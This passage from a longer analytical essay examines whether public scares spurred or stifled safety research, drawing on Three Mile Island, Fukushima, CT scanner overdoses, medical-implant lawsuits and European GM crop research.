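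The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the study to reassure people, which damaged the study's credibility. The commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker. The study's summary was similarly confident, although the calculations behind it were very uncertain. After a congressman complained, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked outside experts to review the study. In 1978 they praised its methods but concluded that it had considerably understated its uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in the NRC publication *The Reactor Safety Study* that a senior official remembered this as having a chilling effect on the staff.

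The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later. Rasmussen's team had not foreseen its exact sequence or imagined that operators would turn off pumps they needed. But they had identified small leaks and human error as major causes of meltdowns, whereas most safety work had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Official inquiries called for more use of the team's method, and researchers began new studies of earthquakes, fires and human error. By 1982 the NRC was using the method to review licences and set research priorities.

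Public distrust had helped to create the method and then nearly ended its use. The accident did more than distrust to revive it, because it showed that the study had covered the right risks. A scare without a meltdown could hardly have shown this. The method still has critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which objects that plant risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows.

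An earlier accident gives some idea of what engineers might have done without a national panic. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including 628 important to safety. It frightened far fewer people than Three Mile Island did. Even so, the NRC changed its approach to fire protection, and universities, companies and the agency itself began to assess the risk of fires. A broader programme on the gaps in Rasmussen's study, including a fire study at Sandia National Laboratories, began only after Three Mile Island in March 1979. Levine, who had become the NRC's head of research, had been trying to start that sort of work since 1976, so Three Mile Island seems to have sped up existing plans.

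### Research money

The NRC's spending on safety research rose steeply and then fell almost as steeply. The figures below come from *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to the National Research Council's 1986 report *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*. The NRC figures in 1985 prices are approximate and use the same inflation adjustment that the appendix applies to the industry's research.

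| Millions of dollars | 1975 | 1981 | 1985 or 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety research | 52 | 209 | 108 |
| The same in 1985 prices | 98 | 255 | 105 |
| Utilities' joint nuclear research, 1985 prices | 28 | 67 | 61 |

The NRC's research budget quadrupled between 1975 and 1981, or grew to about two and a half times its 1975 level after inflation. By 1986, its inflation-adjusted budget was only slightly larger than in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

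The NRC's research budget was already rising before Three Mile Island. By 1975 the agency was funding the largest single project, a test reactor in Idaho on which researchers simulated the loss of cooling water. Contracts in Idaho accounted for about 40 per cent of the research budget in both 1975 and 1981, so they grew about as fast as the rest of it. Without yearly totals for the late 1970s, we cannot tell how much the accident added to the increase.

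The accident had a clearer effect on what researchers studied. They had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but afterwards they turned to melting cores and the strength of containment buildings. The National Academies name Three Mile Island as the main catalyst for this change. When the budget halved between 1981 and 1986, the NRC closed the Idaho project but doubled its spending on risk assessment. Funding for Sandia, which studied severe accidents, held steady at about $24 million a year.

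Research on human error did not last as well. By 1986 the NRC had almost none in its budget, although operators' confusion had been central to the accident. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research*, another chapter of the 1986 report, treated this as a sign of serious problems in how the agency set priorities. It traced part of the problem to a 1980 reorganisation that merged the research office with the office that wrote standards. Standards staff gradually took over the management of research, and "regulatory formalism" displaced technical skill. This is a plausible case of crowding out, because the merger was meant to turn research into better rules but left the agency less able to do research.

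The same chapter has rare direct evidence on recruitment. According to the chapter, weak public support for nuclear power made careers in the field uncertain and reduced the supply of researchers and research managers. Fear of a technology may therefore keep away people who could make it safer. The chapter gives no figure for how many stayed away, and the shrinking budget was itself a good reason to work elsewhere.

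According to *1987 NRC budget*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear News, the NRC's total budget for 1987 was $26 million lower than for 1986, and most of the cut fell on research at national laboratories. The cuts also had causes unrelated to public opinion, since Congress was reducing the federal deficit and the agency had fewer reactors to license. Still, the pattern resembles Downs's cycle, in which an agency survives the public's loss of interest with less money than it needs.

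Utilities did not obviously spend more on research after the accident either. The nuclear budget of the Electric Power Research Institute, which they fund jointly, peaked in real terms in 1978, the year before the accident. Only about a third of the institute's nuclear spending in 1985 went to safety. But utilities also paid for INPO, for changes to their plants and for groups that studied particular faults.

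In 1981 the nuclear industry began a large joint study of severe accidents, partly to head off new rules, and by 1984 it had concluded that the risks were much smaller than earlier studies suggested. The project still produced computer models and a way for utilities to check their own plants for weaknesses. As with the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, the prospect of strict regulation gave its opponents a reason to pay for safety research.

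Safety accounted for roughly 37 per cent of research funding in the 1986 figures. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the utilities' institute planned or spent about $356 million on research. Nearly all of the NRC's $109 million was for safety, as was about $22 million of the institute's budget. The estimate excludes the little that the department spent on safety. The share is high, but it also leaves out research by manufacturers and the far larger sums that utilities spent on building plants.

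Federal funding for nuclear research shrank further in the 1990s. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors, reports that it fell from $548 million in 1993 to $85 million by 2001, and says that many young researchers left and enrolment in most university programmes declined. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Policy* (2000) confirms a substantial reduction and explains that the Clinton administration preferred energy efficiency and alternative sources. Lingering fear may have made the cuts easier, but they came more than a decade after Three Mile Island and affected reactor development as well as safety research.

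### The plants' safety record

While safety research lost funding, American plants became much more reliable. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998) reports that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to almost none in 1997. Over the same period, workers' collective radiation exposure fell by 70 per cent at one of the two main types of reactor and by nearly 80 per cent at the other. The institute lobbies for the industry, but the regulator's figures show the same general trend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Trends in Nuclear Plant Performance* shows average significant events per reactor falling from almost 2.5 in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007. The commission's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that the average had by then been close to zero for more than 25 years.

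Progress was uneven. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that six of its seven indicators had levelled off or risen slightly, while automatic shutdowns were still decreasing. Fewer shutdowns mean that fewer faults are setting off the safety systems, but they do not prove that a meltdown has become less likely, because meltdowns are too rare to show a trend.

The timing suggests that training and better management did more for these indicators than new research, although changes in plant design may have drawn on experiments from the 1970s. Utilities also had a financial motive. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, and a plant that keeps running sells more electricity. Plants ran at an average of 54 per cent of capacity in 1980 and 75.9 per cent in 1995. A 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected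 shutdowns and more time at full power. Utilities would have had good reason to pursue those gains without public alarm, but they had not organised to do so before 1979.

### Patents after accidents

Patents are another measure of technical work. Berthélemy (2012), in *What drives innovation in nuclear reactors technologies?*, counted 7,999 patent applications for reactor technology in twelve wealthy countries between 1974 and 2008. He compared each country's yearly total with its public research spending, its reactor construction and the capacity of the plants it cancelled. He measured safety regulation by how often reactors stopped for inspections and how often regulators closed them for breaking safety rules. His model allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

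Reactor cancellations were associated with less innovation, and inspections with more. In Berthélemy's main model, a year in which a country cancelled one 1,000-megawatt reactor would have about a third fewer patent applications than an otherwise similar year with no cancellation. The model also implies about a fifth more applications if the average reactor stopped for inspection twice a year instead of once. Closures by regulators were associated with fewer patents, perhaps because the operators that broke the rules were already short of money.

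Berthélemy treats cancellations as a political consequence of Three Mile Island and the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. This is questionable because 41 of the 51 cancelled plants were in the United States, where utilities also abandoned plants that had become too expensive or were no longer needed. A shrinking industry would patent less regardless of why it shrank. Patenting also did not collapse after Three Mile Island. It peaked at 371 applications in 1984 and reached its low of 82 in 2005.

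The finding on inspections was not consistent when Berthélemy gave more weight to frequently cited patents. The effect was positive in some versions of the model and negative in others. A more serious problem for questions about safety is that he did not separate patents that make reactors safer from those that make them cheaper. The study supports the view that nuclear engineering declines when countries stop building reactors, but it cannot show whether safety engineering declined faster or slower than the rest.

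China's share of nuclear patents rose from 1.3 per cent in 2008 to 13.4 per cent in 2023, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF emphasises the Chinese state's support for its own industry, and China's share would have risen anyway as other countries patented less. The rise therefore may not mean that work moved to China from elsewhere.

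### Did fear end the building of reactors?

Many supporters of nuclear power believe that Three Mile Island stopped its growth in America and that the rules that followed made it too expensive to revive. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the accident stopped the reactor fleet from growing and stifled innovation. They estimate that more nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and about 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions. If they are right, alarm about the small risk from nuclear power left Americans exposed to a much larger risk from other energy sources.

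Their estimate depends on how many reactors utilities would have built without the accident. Judging by orders, that number was probably far below the thousand that planners once expected by 2000. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only a handful a year from 1975, and two in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the oil crisis, borrowing had become expensive and reactors were costing far more than utilities had planned. The accident cannot have caused the collapse in orders, because the collapse came first, but it may well have prevented a recovery. Some construction continued after the accident, and more than 40 plants entered service between 1980 and 1998. Utilities had started building most of these before the accident.

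The complaint about cost is stronger. Construction costs had been climbing since the late 1960s, but they rose most for plants that were half-built in 1979, where new requirements forced crews to change designs and redo finished work. Poor productivity on building sites and interest on loans during long delays also contributed to the increase. France, where the public was calmer, kept building through the 1980s, and its costs rose much more slowly. But France had many other advantages, including a single state utility that built standard designs, so fear alone cannot explain the gap.

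Some of the rules were probably poor value. When Levine compared the regulations of 1975 with Rasmussen's results, he found that some were too strict and others too weak. Those regulations predated the Three Mile Island accident, so alarm over it did not create the problem. The Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledges that the changes of the 1980s also raised running costs, because plants needed more staff, but it credits the same changes with improving output. Running costs per unit of electricity fell by more than a fifth between 1990 and 1996. The criticism that the rules were costly and brought little benefit therefore applies better to the plants that were half-built in 1979 than to those already running.

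### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. The reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi station shut down, and emergency power kept them cool until a tsunami knocked out the generators and three cores melted. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. After Fukushima, the agency ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators where a flood or earthquake would not destroy them.

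The Fukushima accident also changed research on fuel. Most reactors hold their uranium in zirconium tubes, which react with very hot steam and release hydrogen. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima. Congress told the Department of Energy to develop fuel that could survive longer without cooling, and the department paid manufacturers to test coated tubes, new alloys and sturdier pellets. The department already had a programme to improve reactor fuel, so the accident both redirected existing work and attracted money, much as Three Mile Island had done.

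The first trial assemblies went into a reactor in Georgia in 2018, and utilities were still testing the new fuels in 2025. By then the fuels' appeal was partly commercial, because they may let a reactor run longer before refuelling. The research is technical safety work, but its benefits have been slow to arrive, and no commercial reactor has yet needed the extra protection.

European governments responded to Fukushima with stress tests. In 2011 and 2012, operators across the European Union calculated how their plants would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods and with the loss of power or cooling. National regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries reviewed them. Almost every plant needed improvements, which the European Commission estimated would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion in total.

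The tests were mostly done on paper and left out terrorist attacks, so critics could reasonably call them incomplete. They still had practical effects, because regulators followed them with national plans for backup generators, flood barriers and other equipment, although some countries were slow to finish. In 2014 the European Union also required member countries to review a chosen safety topic together at least every six years. The first review covered ageing equipment, and the second, which began in 2023, covered fire protection.

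Camacho writes that Fukushima halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States. As in 1979, the industry was already in trouble, this time because of cheap natural gas and weak demand after the financial crisis. In February 2012, less than a year after the accident, the NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They began operating in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

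Public fear made a bigger difference in Germany. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors to close temporarily, and that summer parliament made the closures permanent and set dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. But Germany had first passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so the decision after Fukushima brought back an earlier policy and sped it up.

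The closures made German reactors safer but did less for nuclear safety as a field. Siemens, which had built the country's reactors, announced in September 2011 that it was leaving the nuclear business, and students had little reason to train for an industry that was due to shut down. The government continued to pay for reactor safety research, and in 2020 it adopted a plan to preserve expertise, because Germany would still need specialists to dismantle its plants, manage their waste and judge the safety of reactors just across its borders. Experience of running a plant is harder to maintain with grants. The Biblis power station, where German researchers had carried out their own version of Rasmussen's study in the years after Three Mile Island, was among the plants that closed in 2011.

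## Medical devices: the CT radiation scare and the implant lawsuits

The count of nuclear patents mixed inventions that made reactors safer with inventions that made them cheaper. The US patent office files many safety inventions for medical scanners under separate headings, which Galasso and Luo (2019) used in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* to measure how safety work changed after a scare about CT scanners. They also studied an earlier case in which lawsuits over medical implants reduced innovation. The two studies come closer to a controlled experiment than anything available for gene splicing or nuclear power.

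### The overdoses

A CT (computed tomography) scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer combines them into cross-sections of the body. A CT scan of the chest delivers about 350 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. On 8 October 2009 the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The hospital had reconfigured a scanner the year before to get a better view of blood flow, and got the settings wrong. A week later the New York Times reported that another California hospital had scanned a two-year-old boy for 68 minutes, when the procedure normally takes a few minutes. The newspaper published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years.

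In a 2002 survey, 3 per cent of patients believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25 per cent in a 2010 survey. Some specialists thought the fear had gone too far. The medical physicist Cynthia McCollough complained that news articles rarely mentioned that a typical chest scan gives about as much radiation as a year of radon gas in an average home.

The FDA finished its investigation in October 2010, having found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules and that their scanners were safe if hospitals followed the instructions. There was no recall. Congress held a hearing, and 134 members sponsored a bill to require certification for people who operate such machines, but it never became law. Manufacturers therefore faced public fear but little new regulation, which makes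 the effect of the fear easier to isolate.

### Comparing two changes

Galasso and Luo used difference in differences, the method that Currie and colleagues applied to waste sites. Suppose companies file 10 patents a year on safer batteries for electric bicycles and 20 on brakes, and then a series of battery fires alarms the public.

| Patents per year | Battery safety | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 10 | 20 |
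| After the alarm | 18 | 23 |
| Change | +8 | +3 |

Brake patents rose by 3 although nobody was worried about brakes. Battery-safety patents would presumably also have risen by 3 without the alarm, from 10 to 13, so the alarm gets the credit for the other 5:

(18 − 10) − (23 − 20) = 5

That is an increase of 5/13, or 38 per cent, over the expected number.

This calculation can go wrong if battery patents were already growing faster than brake patents before the fires, because the result of 5 would then include part of that earlier trend. It can also go wrong if the alarm affects the comparison group. If companies moved engineers from brakes to batteries and brake patents fell to 17, the calculation would give 8 − (−3) = 11, which would count lost work on brakes as extra work on batteries.

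### More safety inventions

The patent study covered applications from 2005 to 2015 in 140 categories of invention for diagnostic devices that use radiation. Eight of the categories concerned safety, such as shielding, control of exposure and detection of faults, and the other 132 served as the comparison group. From 2010 onwards, each safety category had on average 1.78 more applications a year than the 1.63 expected from the comparison group, an increase of about 110 per cent.

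The true figure may be lower, because 87 per cent of the safety patents came from organisations that also patented in the comparison group and could have moved engineers from that work to safety. Galasso and Luo therefore tried more distant comparison groups, first MRI, ultrasound and other diagnostic devices that do not use radiation, and then implants such as artificial joints. Most of these tests gave increases of 56 to 87 per cent. When they dropped every organisation that patented in both safety and implants, the increase was 36 per cent, but this removed more than half of the safety patents.

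The timing fits the scare reasonably well. Before 2009 the gap between the two groups was steady. News coverage of scanner radiation spiked in 2010, and safety patents began to climb after that year, although the difference became statistically clear only in 2013. Some lag is expected because research takes time, but a longer lag makes other causes harder to rule out.

The scare affected new products sooner. Manufacturers must notify the FDA before they sell a moderate-risk device, and Galasso and Luo compared these notifications for 19 types of radiation device with those for 1,458 other types. Notifications for radiation devices rose by about 30 per cent relative to the others, and nearly all of the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned "dose".

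This happened even though, from the last quarter of 2009, the FDA took substantially longer to approve radiation devices relative to other devices, probably because its reviewers were examining them more closely. Manufacturers kept applying despite the closer scrutiny, which may have caught some faults or may only have kept safer machines off the market for longer.

Patents are an imperfect measure of safety. A company can patent a shield and never build it, and an on-screen warning may prevent overdoses without being patentable. Neither patents nor FDA applications measure how many patients avoided an overdose or cancer. The main estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only eight safety categories, and its margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 3.4 extra patents per category per year.

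The study has no figures for research spending, so it cannot show what share went to safety. The closest substitute is patent data. Among patents filed mainly under other categories, the share that also listed a safety category rose from 9 per cent in 2005–09 to 19 per cent in 2010–15, which suggests that safety work grew faster than the field as a whole.

### Quick fixes and an old technique

Some of the new safety features were simple and needed little research. Manufacturers added dose displays, alerts for doses above a preset limit, software that recorded doses in a standard form, and revised instructions for certain scans. The chief executive of Cedars-Sinai had asked for displays, alerts and password protection immediately after the overdoses became public. The FDA later recommended similar features to the manufacturers' association, which published a standard for dose alerts in October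 2010. These changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong, since a technician who sees a warning can stop the scan.

The other, more ambitious response was iterative reconstruction, a different way of computing the image. For over 30 years, scanners had mostly used filtered back projection, which converts X-ray measurements into an image in a single quick calculation but produces grainier images at lower doses. In iterative reconstruction, the computer starts with a guess at the image, checks it against the measurements, corrects it and repeats the process. This produces usable images from much less radiation. VoxEU's *Risk-mitigating technologies*, a column by Galasso and Luo, puts the reduction at 80 to 90 per cent.

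Iterative reconstruction dates from the 1970s, but at the time it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method, and manufacturers shelved it. When they brought it back after the scare, it was still slower, and the images looked smooth and artificial. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. GE and Siemens offered the technique in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi in 2015. About half of the CT systems introduced after 2010 included it as an option.

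Iterative reconstruction reduces the radiation from ordinary scans, which newspaper readers had begun to worry about. It would not have prevented the overdoses at Cedars-Sinai, where the hospital had chosen the wrong settings. This suggests that manufacturers were responding to the alarm and not only to the accident. But GE and Siemens could hardly have developed the technique from nothing within a year, and faster computers had been weakening the original reason for shelving it. So the scare probably brought an existing idea to market sooner, much as Three Mile Island sped up research that Levine already wanted to do.

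None of the eight safety categories specifically covers image reconstruction, so the 110 per cent rise may leave out much of the work on the most important improvement.

### What hospitals would pay for

Manufacturers had known about radiation doses for years and had made some efforts to reduce them. But as one industry insider told Galasso and Luo, doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff", so a scanner that gave a lower dose and a worse picture was hard to sell.

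Galasso and Luo describe the hospital's choice with a simple formula. A scanner's value to the hospital is

value = b − rH

where b is the quality of the scanner apart from safety, r is its level of radiation risk and H is what the hospital expects excess radiation to cost, including harm to patients and lawsuits. Suppose that the old scanner has a quality of 80 and a risk of 0.6, while a new one has a quality of 70 and a risk of 0.2. If H is 20, the old scanner is worth 80 − 12 = 68 and the new one 70 − 4 = 66, so the hospital keeps the old one. If a scare doubles H to 40, the values become 56 and 62, and the hospital prefers the new scanner although neither machine has changed.

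Fear does not always increase innovation as a whole, because it also makes companies stop developing sharper but riskier scanners. In the model, the gains outweigh the losses if existing products are much less safe than science would allow. If the products are already about as safe as they can be, fear may do little except discourage investment.

Hospitals' behaviour fits this account. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, high-radiation scans fell by about 20 per cent relative to other scans. Yet hospitals and clinics became about 25 per cent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner, relative to a chest X-ray machine. Falling use would normally reduce purchases, so this suggests that buyers wanted safer machines. Both effects were stronger in California and Alabama, the states with the six hospitals the FDA had investigated. A Minnesota clinic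 advertised its low-dose scanner to patients, and its head of radiology called the technology "a real selling point".

Fewer scans also meant less radiation, whatever machine the hospital used. Some patients may have missed a useful diagnosis because they were not scanned, which would count against the benefits of the scare, but the study did not measure this.

Regulation explains less of the response. The FDA's recommendations and the industry's standards covered alerts and other quick fixes, but iterative reconstruction went far beyond them. Liability law had not changed, although fear of lawsuits was probably one reason hospitals wanted safer scanners.

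Established companies had an advantage in meeting this demand. The published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* reports that large manufacturers increased their new products more than small ones, and responded more strongly with the radical technique. The scare may have strengthened the companies that already dominated the market, including GE, whose scanners had been involved in the overdoses.

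### The implant lawsuits

Galasso and Luo found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) that fear of lawsuits had the opposite effect on medical implants in the 1990s. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Surgeons then found that its implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing a large number of lawsuits.

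Patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants in total. It won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, and in January 1993 DuPont told its customers it would do the same within about a year. In a survey for the device industry, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. As a result, companies that made heart valves or pacemakers ran short of materials, although their products had nothing to do with jaw joints. At some of these companies, finding and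 stockpiling supplies crowded out spending on new products.

Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, using 46,645 patents in 2,696 categories. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that problems with those products would not drive the result. From 1990, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected based on the trend in other devices, a fall of 36 per cent. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half relative to other high-risk devices.

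The shortage of materials seems to have been an important cause of the fall in implant patents, beyond any loss of confidence among patients or fear of lawsuits among manufacturers. Implant patents by American companies fell significantly further than those by foreign companies, which faced similar risks when they sold implants in the United States but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. Hospital records showed no significant drop in implant operations, and the FDA was not taking longer to approve implants. Patents on the polymers used in implants did not decline, even at DuPont, which suggests that the suppliers' own research did not suffer.

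The study counts all implant inventions, not just those that improve safety. Some of the devices that never appeared might have harmed people. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure does not fully account for injuries that the slowdown may have prevented. The result is therefore strong evidence that liability reduced innovation but weaker evidence that it reduced technical safety work, although a company that cannot buy materials will struggle to build a safer implant.

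### Why the outcomes differed

In the CT case, much of the legal risk fell on hospitals, which could reduce it by buying better scanners, and manufacturers could profit by making them. DuPont had no comparable way to protect itself, because it neither designed nor tested Vitek's jaw implants. Its surest way to avoid similar lawsuits was to stop selling material to implant makers.

A polymer supplier could stop selling to implant makers and lose little money, because implants brought suppliers about 0.005 per cent of what they earned from other industries. GE and Siemens, by contrast, each had between 20 and 25 per cent of the American CT market in 2014, so leaving it would have meant giving up a large business to their competitors.

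Scanner manufacturers also had a remedy to sell, and hospitals could judge it by comparing radiation doses. Many implant makers had no ready substitute for the materials they lost. Suppliers could not easily tell a careful implant maker from a careless one, and many therefore refused to sell to either.

Two episodes are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what happens when patients sue the company that designed the product. They followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. Its applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and its patenting did not slow down.

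Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones. Supporters of liability would hope for this result, although the delay may have left patients with older designs for years. The law may cause some of the delay, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use a redesign to argue that the original product was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit.

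Congress tried to bring the material suppliers back with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The law protected them from liability for implants if they had no part in designing or making the device and their material was not defective. Implant makers remained liable for their own products. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years, but manufacturers had also been finding new suppliers and offering them stronger guarantees, so the law may not have been the only cause.

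## Genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

Europeans became frightened of genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, although there was no confirmed case of anyone falling ill from eating them. By then, plant breeders had taken gene splicing out of the laboratory, mainly to produce maize, soya and oilseed rape that could survive weedkiller or make their own insecticide. The alarm lasted far longer than the one over recombinant DNA, and neither began with an accident. Within a few years, scientists and officials working on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials less than about 100 billionths of a metre across, feared that the public would oppose their work too. They set aside money for safety research before most people had heard of the field.

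### A halt to approvals

The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe in autumn 1996. That March, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. The GM soya was mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, later judged his experiments flawed. By then British newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food" and supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products.

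According to a timeline from the Czech site Enviweb, the European Union had allowed 18 GM plants onto the market by October 1998 and then approved no more for over five years. In June 1999 Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg made the halt explicit. They asked for tighter risk assessment, monitoring and labelling, and gave "the need to restore public and market confidence" as one reason, in a statement reproduced in a Danish parliamentary paper, Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999).

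Ministers agreed the outline of a new law the same month. The environmental news service edie reported that they wanted approvals to expire after ten years at most, companies to make every GM crop traceable, and officials to weigh ethical as well as scientific objections. The law passed in 2001, but the moratorium continued. According to a news story reposted in GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*, Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, had explained in December 2000 that governments wanted to see further proposals before they would discuss ending it. In 2003 the EU added laws on labelling and on tracing ingredients through the food chain. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a maize for import.

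These laws required some technical safety work. Companies now had to assess how a crop might affect the environment and keep monitoring it after it went on sale. Tracing makes it possible to recall a crop that turns out to be dangerous. American food companies had to recall taco shells in 2000 because the shells contained maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed. Labels help shoppers avoid GM food but don't make it safer, and they did not restore confidence. When the EU let countries opt out of growing GM crops in 2015 without having to show any danger, more than half did.

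### What the biosafety research found

The EU began paying for research on GM safety long before the public was alarmed. Between 1985 and 2000 it spent about €70 million on 81 projects involving more than 400 teams, according to *Commission presents GMO research projects* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. From 2001 to 2010 it spent €200 million on 50 projects, according to a European Commission press release carried by WiredGov. Average annual spending therefore rose from about €4.4 million to €20 million, not adjusted for inflation.

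Public alarm cannot explain the whole increase, because the EU's total research budget was also growing. The two figures may also cover different things. The European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* describes the 50 projects as a selection that addresses "areas of major public concern", which suggests that alarm did influence the choice of subjects. But some projects studied ways of modifying plants and microorganisms, so not all of the €200 million went to safety.

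The European Commission concluded from these projects that GM crops pose no greater risk to health or the environment than conventionally bred ones. This conclusion is about the technique in general, and a particular crop can still do damage. The British government spent about £6 million testing that possibility between 1999 and 2003. Farmers at some 60 or 70 sites for each crop sowed half a field with a weedkiller-tolerant GM variety and half with an ordinary one, and researchers counted the weeds, seeds and insects. The GM beet and oilseed rape left fewer weeds and seeds for farmland wildlife to eat, while the GM maize left more. The difference came from the weedkillers that farmers sprayed, and the genetic modification itself had little to do with it.

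The British trials are probably the best example of useful research that the crop alarm produced. The government started them amid the public outcry, and the industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially until the trials were finished. The results could have gone against either side. In 2004 ministers used them to oppose the beet and the oilseed rape and to accept the maize with conditions.

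Few figures exist on safety's share of spending. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament claims in *Séralini proves again that the EU's GMO evaluation process is flawed* that €425 million of EU food and farming research funding went to applying biotechnology and €20 million to evaluating its risks. If both figures are right, safety received about 4.5 per cent of the combined amount. The group opposes GM crops and chose the categories, so this share is only a rough guide.

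### The rat studies after 2012

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini's team at the University of Caen published a two-year study of 200 rats. Some had eaten NK603, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup, and others had drunk Roundup in their water. The team reported more tumours and earlier deaths than in the control group, and newspapers printed photographs of rats with enormous growths. But each group had only ten rats of each sex, and this strain of rat often develops tumours without exposure to either the maize or Roundup. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses GM crops for the EU, rejected the conclusions. The journal retracted the paper, and another journal republished it in 2014.

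Official experts had dismissed the study, but governments still paid to test its claims. By the summer of 2013, the European Commission had offered €3 million for a two-year cancer study of the same maize, and France had offered €2.5 million for research on long-term effects, according to the French monitoring group Inf'OGM (2013). The Commission's money went to the G-TwYST project and France's went to GMO90+. People often group these with GRACE, a larger EU project on a different maize. The budgets below come from *OGM : cinq projets européens pour éviter à terme les analyses de toxicologie* (Meunier, 2014), a critical article written for Inf'OGM.

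| Project | Start | Budget | Maize | Longest rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | June 2012 | €7.8 million | MON810 | 1 year |
| G-TwYST | April 2014 | €3.8 million | NK603 | 2 years |
| GMO90+ | 2014 | €2.5 million | Both | 6 months |

The three budgets add up to €14.1 million, but Séralini's paper can account for at most €6.3 million of that, less than half, because GRACE began three months before the paper came out. In the Assemblée nationale's *Conclusions d'études commandées relatives à la toxicité ou non des OGM*, a member of the French parliament put the cost at more than €15 million and presented all of it as a response to the controversy of 2012.

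G-TwYST was a much stronger experiment than Séralini's. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019, *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*) fed rats a diet containing 11 or 33 per cent GM maize, grown with or without Roundup, and compared them with rats fed a closely related ordinary maize. The cancer study used 50 rats of each sex per group. The researchers chose a strain with fewer spontaneous tumours and sent the feed to the laboratory under code, so that staff would not know which diet each rat ate. They also ran two 90-day studies, raising the share of maize to 50 per cent in one after outside groups asked for it.

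They attributed no harm to the maize, but male rats on the highest dose of Roundup-treated GM maize died significantly earlier than the controls. Seventeen of them died early from pituitary tumours, compared with 12 in the control group. Steinberg and colleagues pointed out that these males had become unusually heavy, which is known to shorten rats' lives, and that such tumours were no more common overall among them (58 per cent) than among the controls (62 per cent). Females on the same diet tended to live longer than their controls. According to the project's final report, published by CORDIS, the males died early because they overate, but those that survived to the end had eaten about as much as the controls. Chance is a simpler explanation. The team made 3,472 comparisons between groups, and no more than about 5 per cent were statistically significant, as one would expect if the maize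 had no effect.

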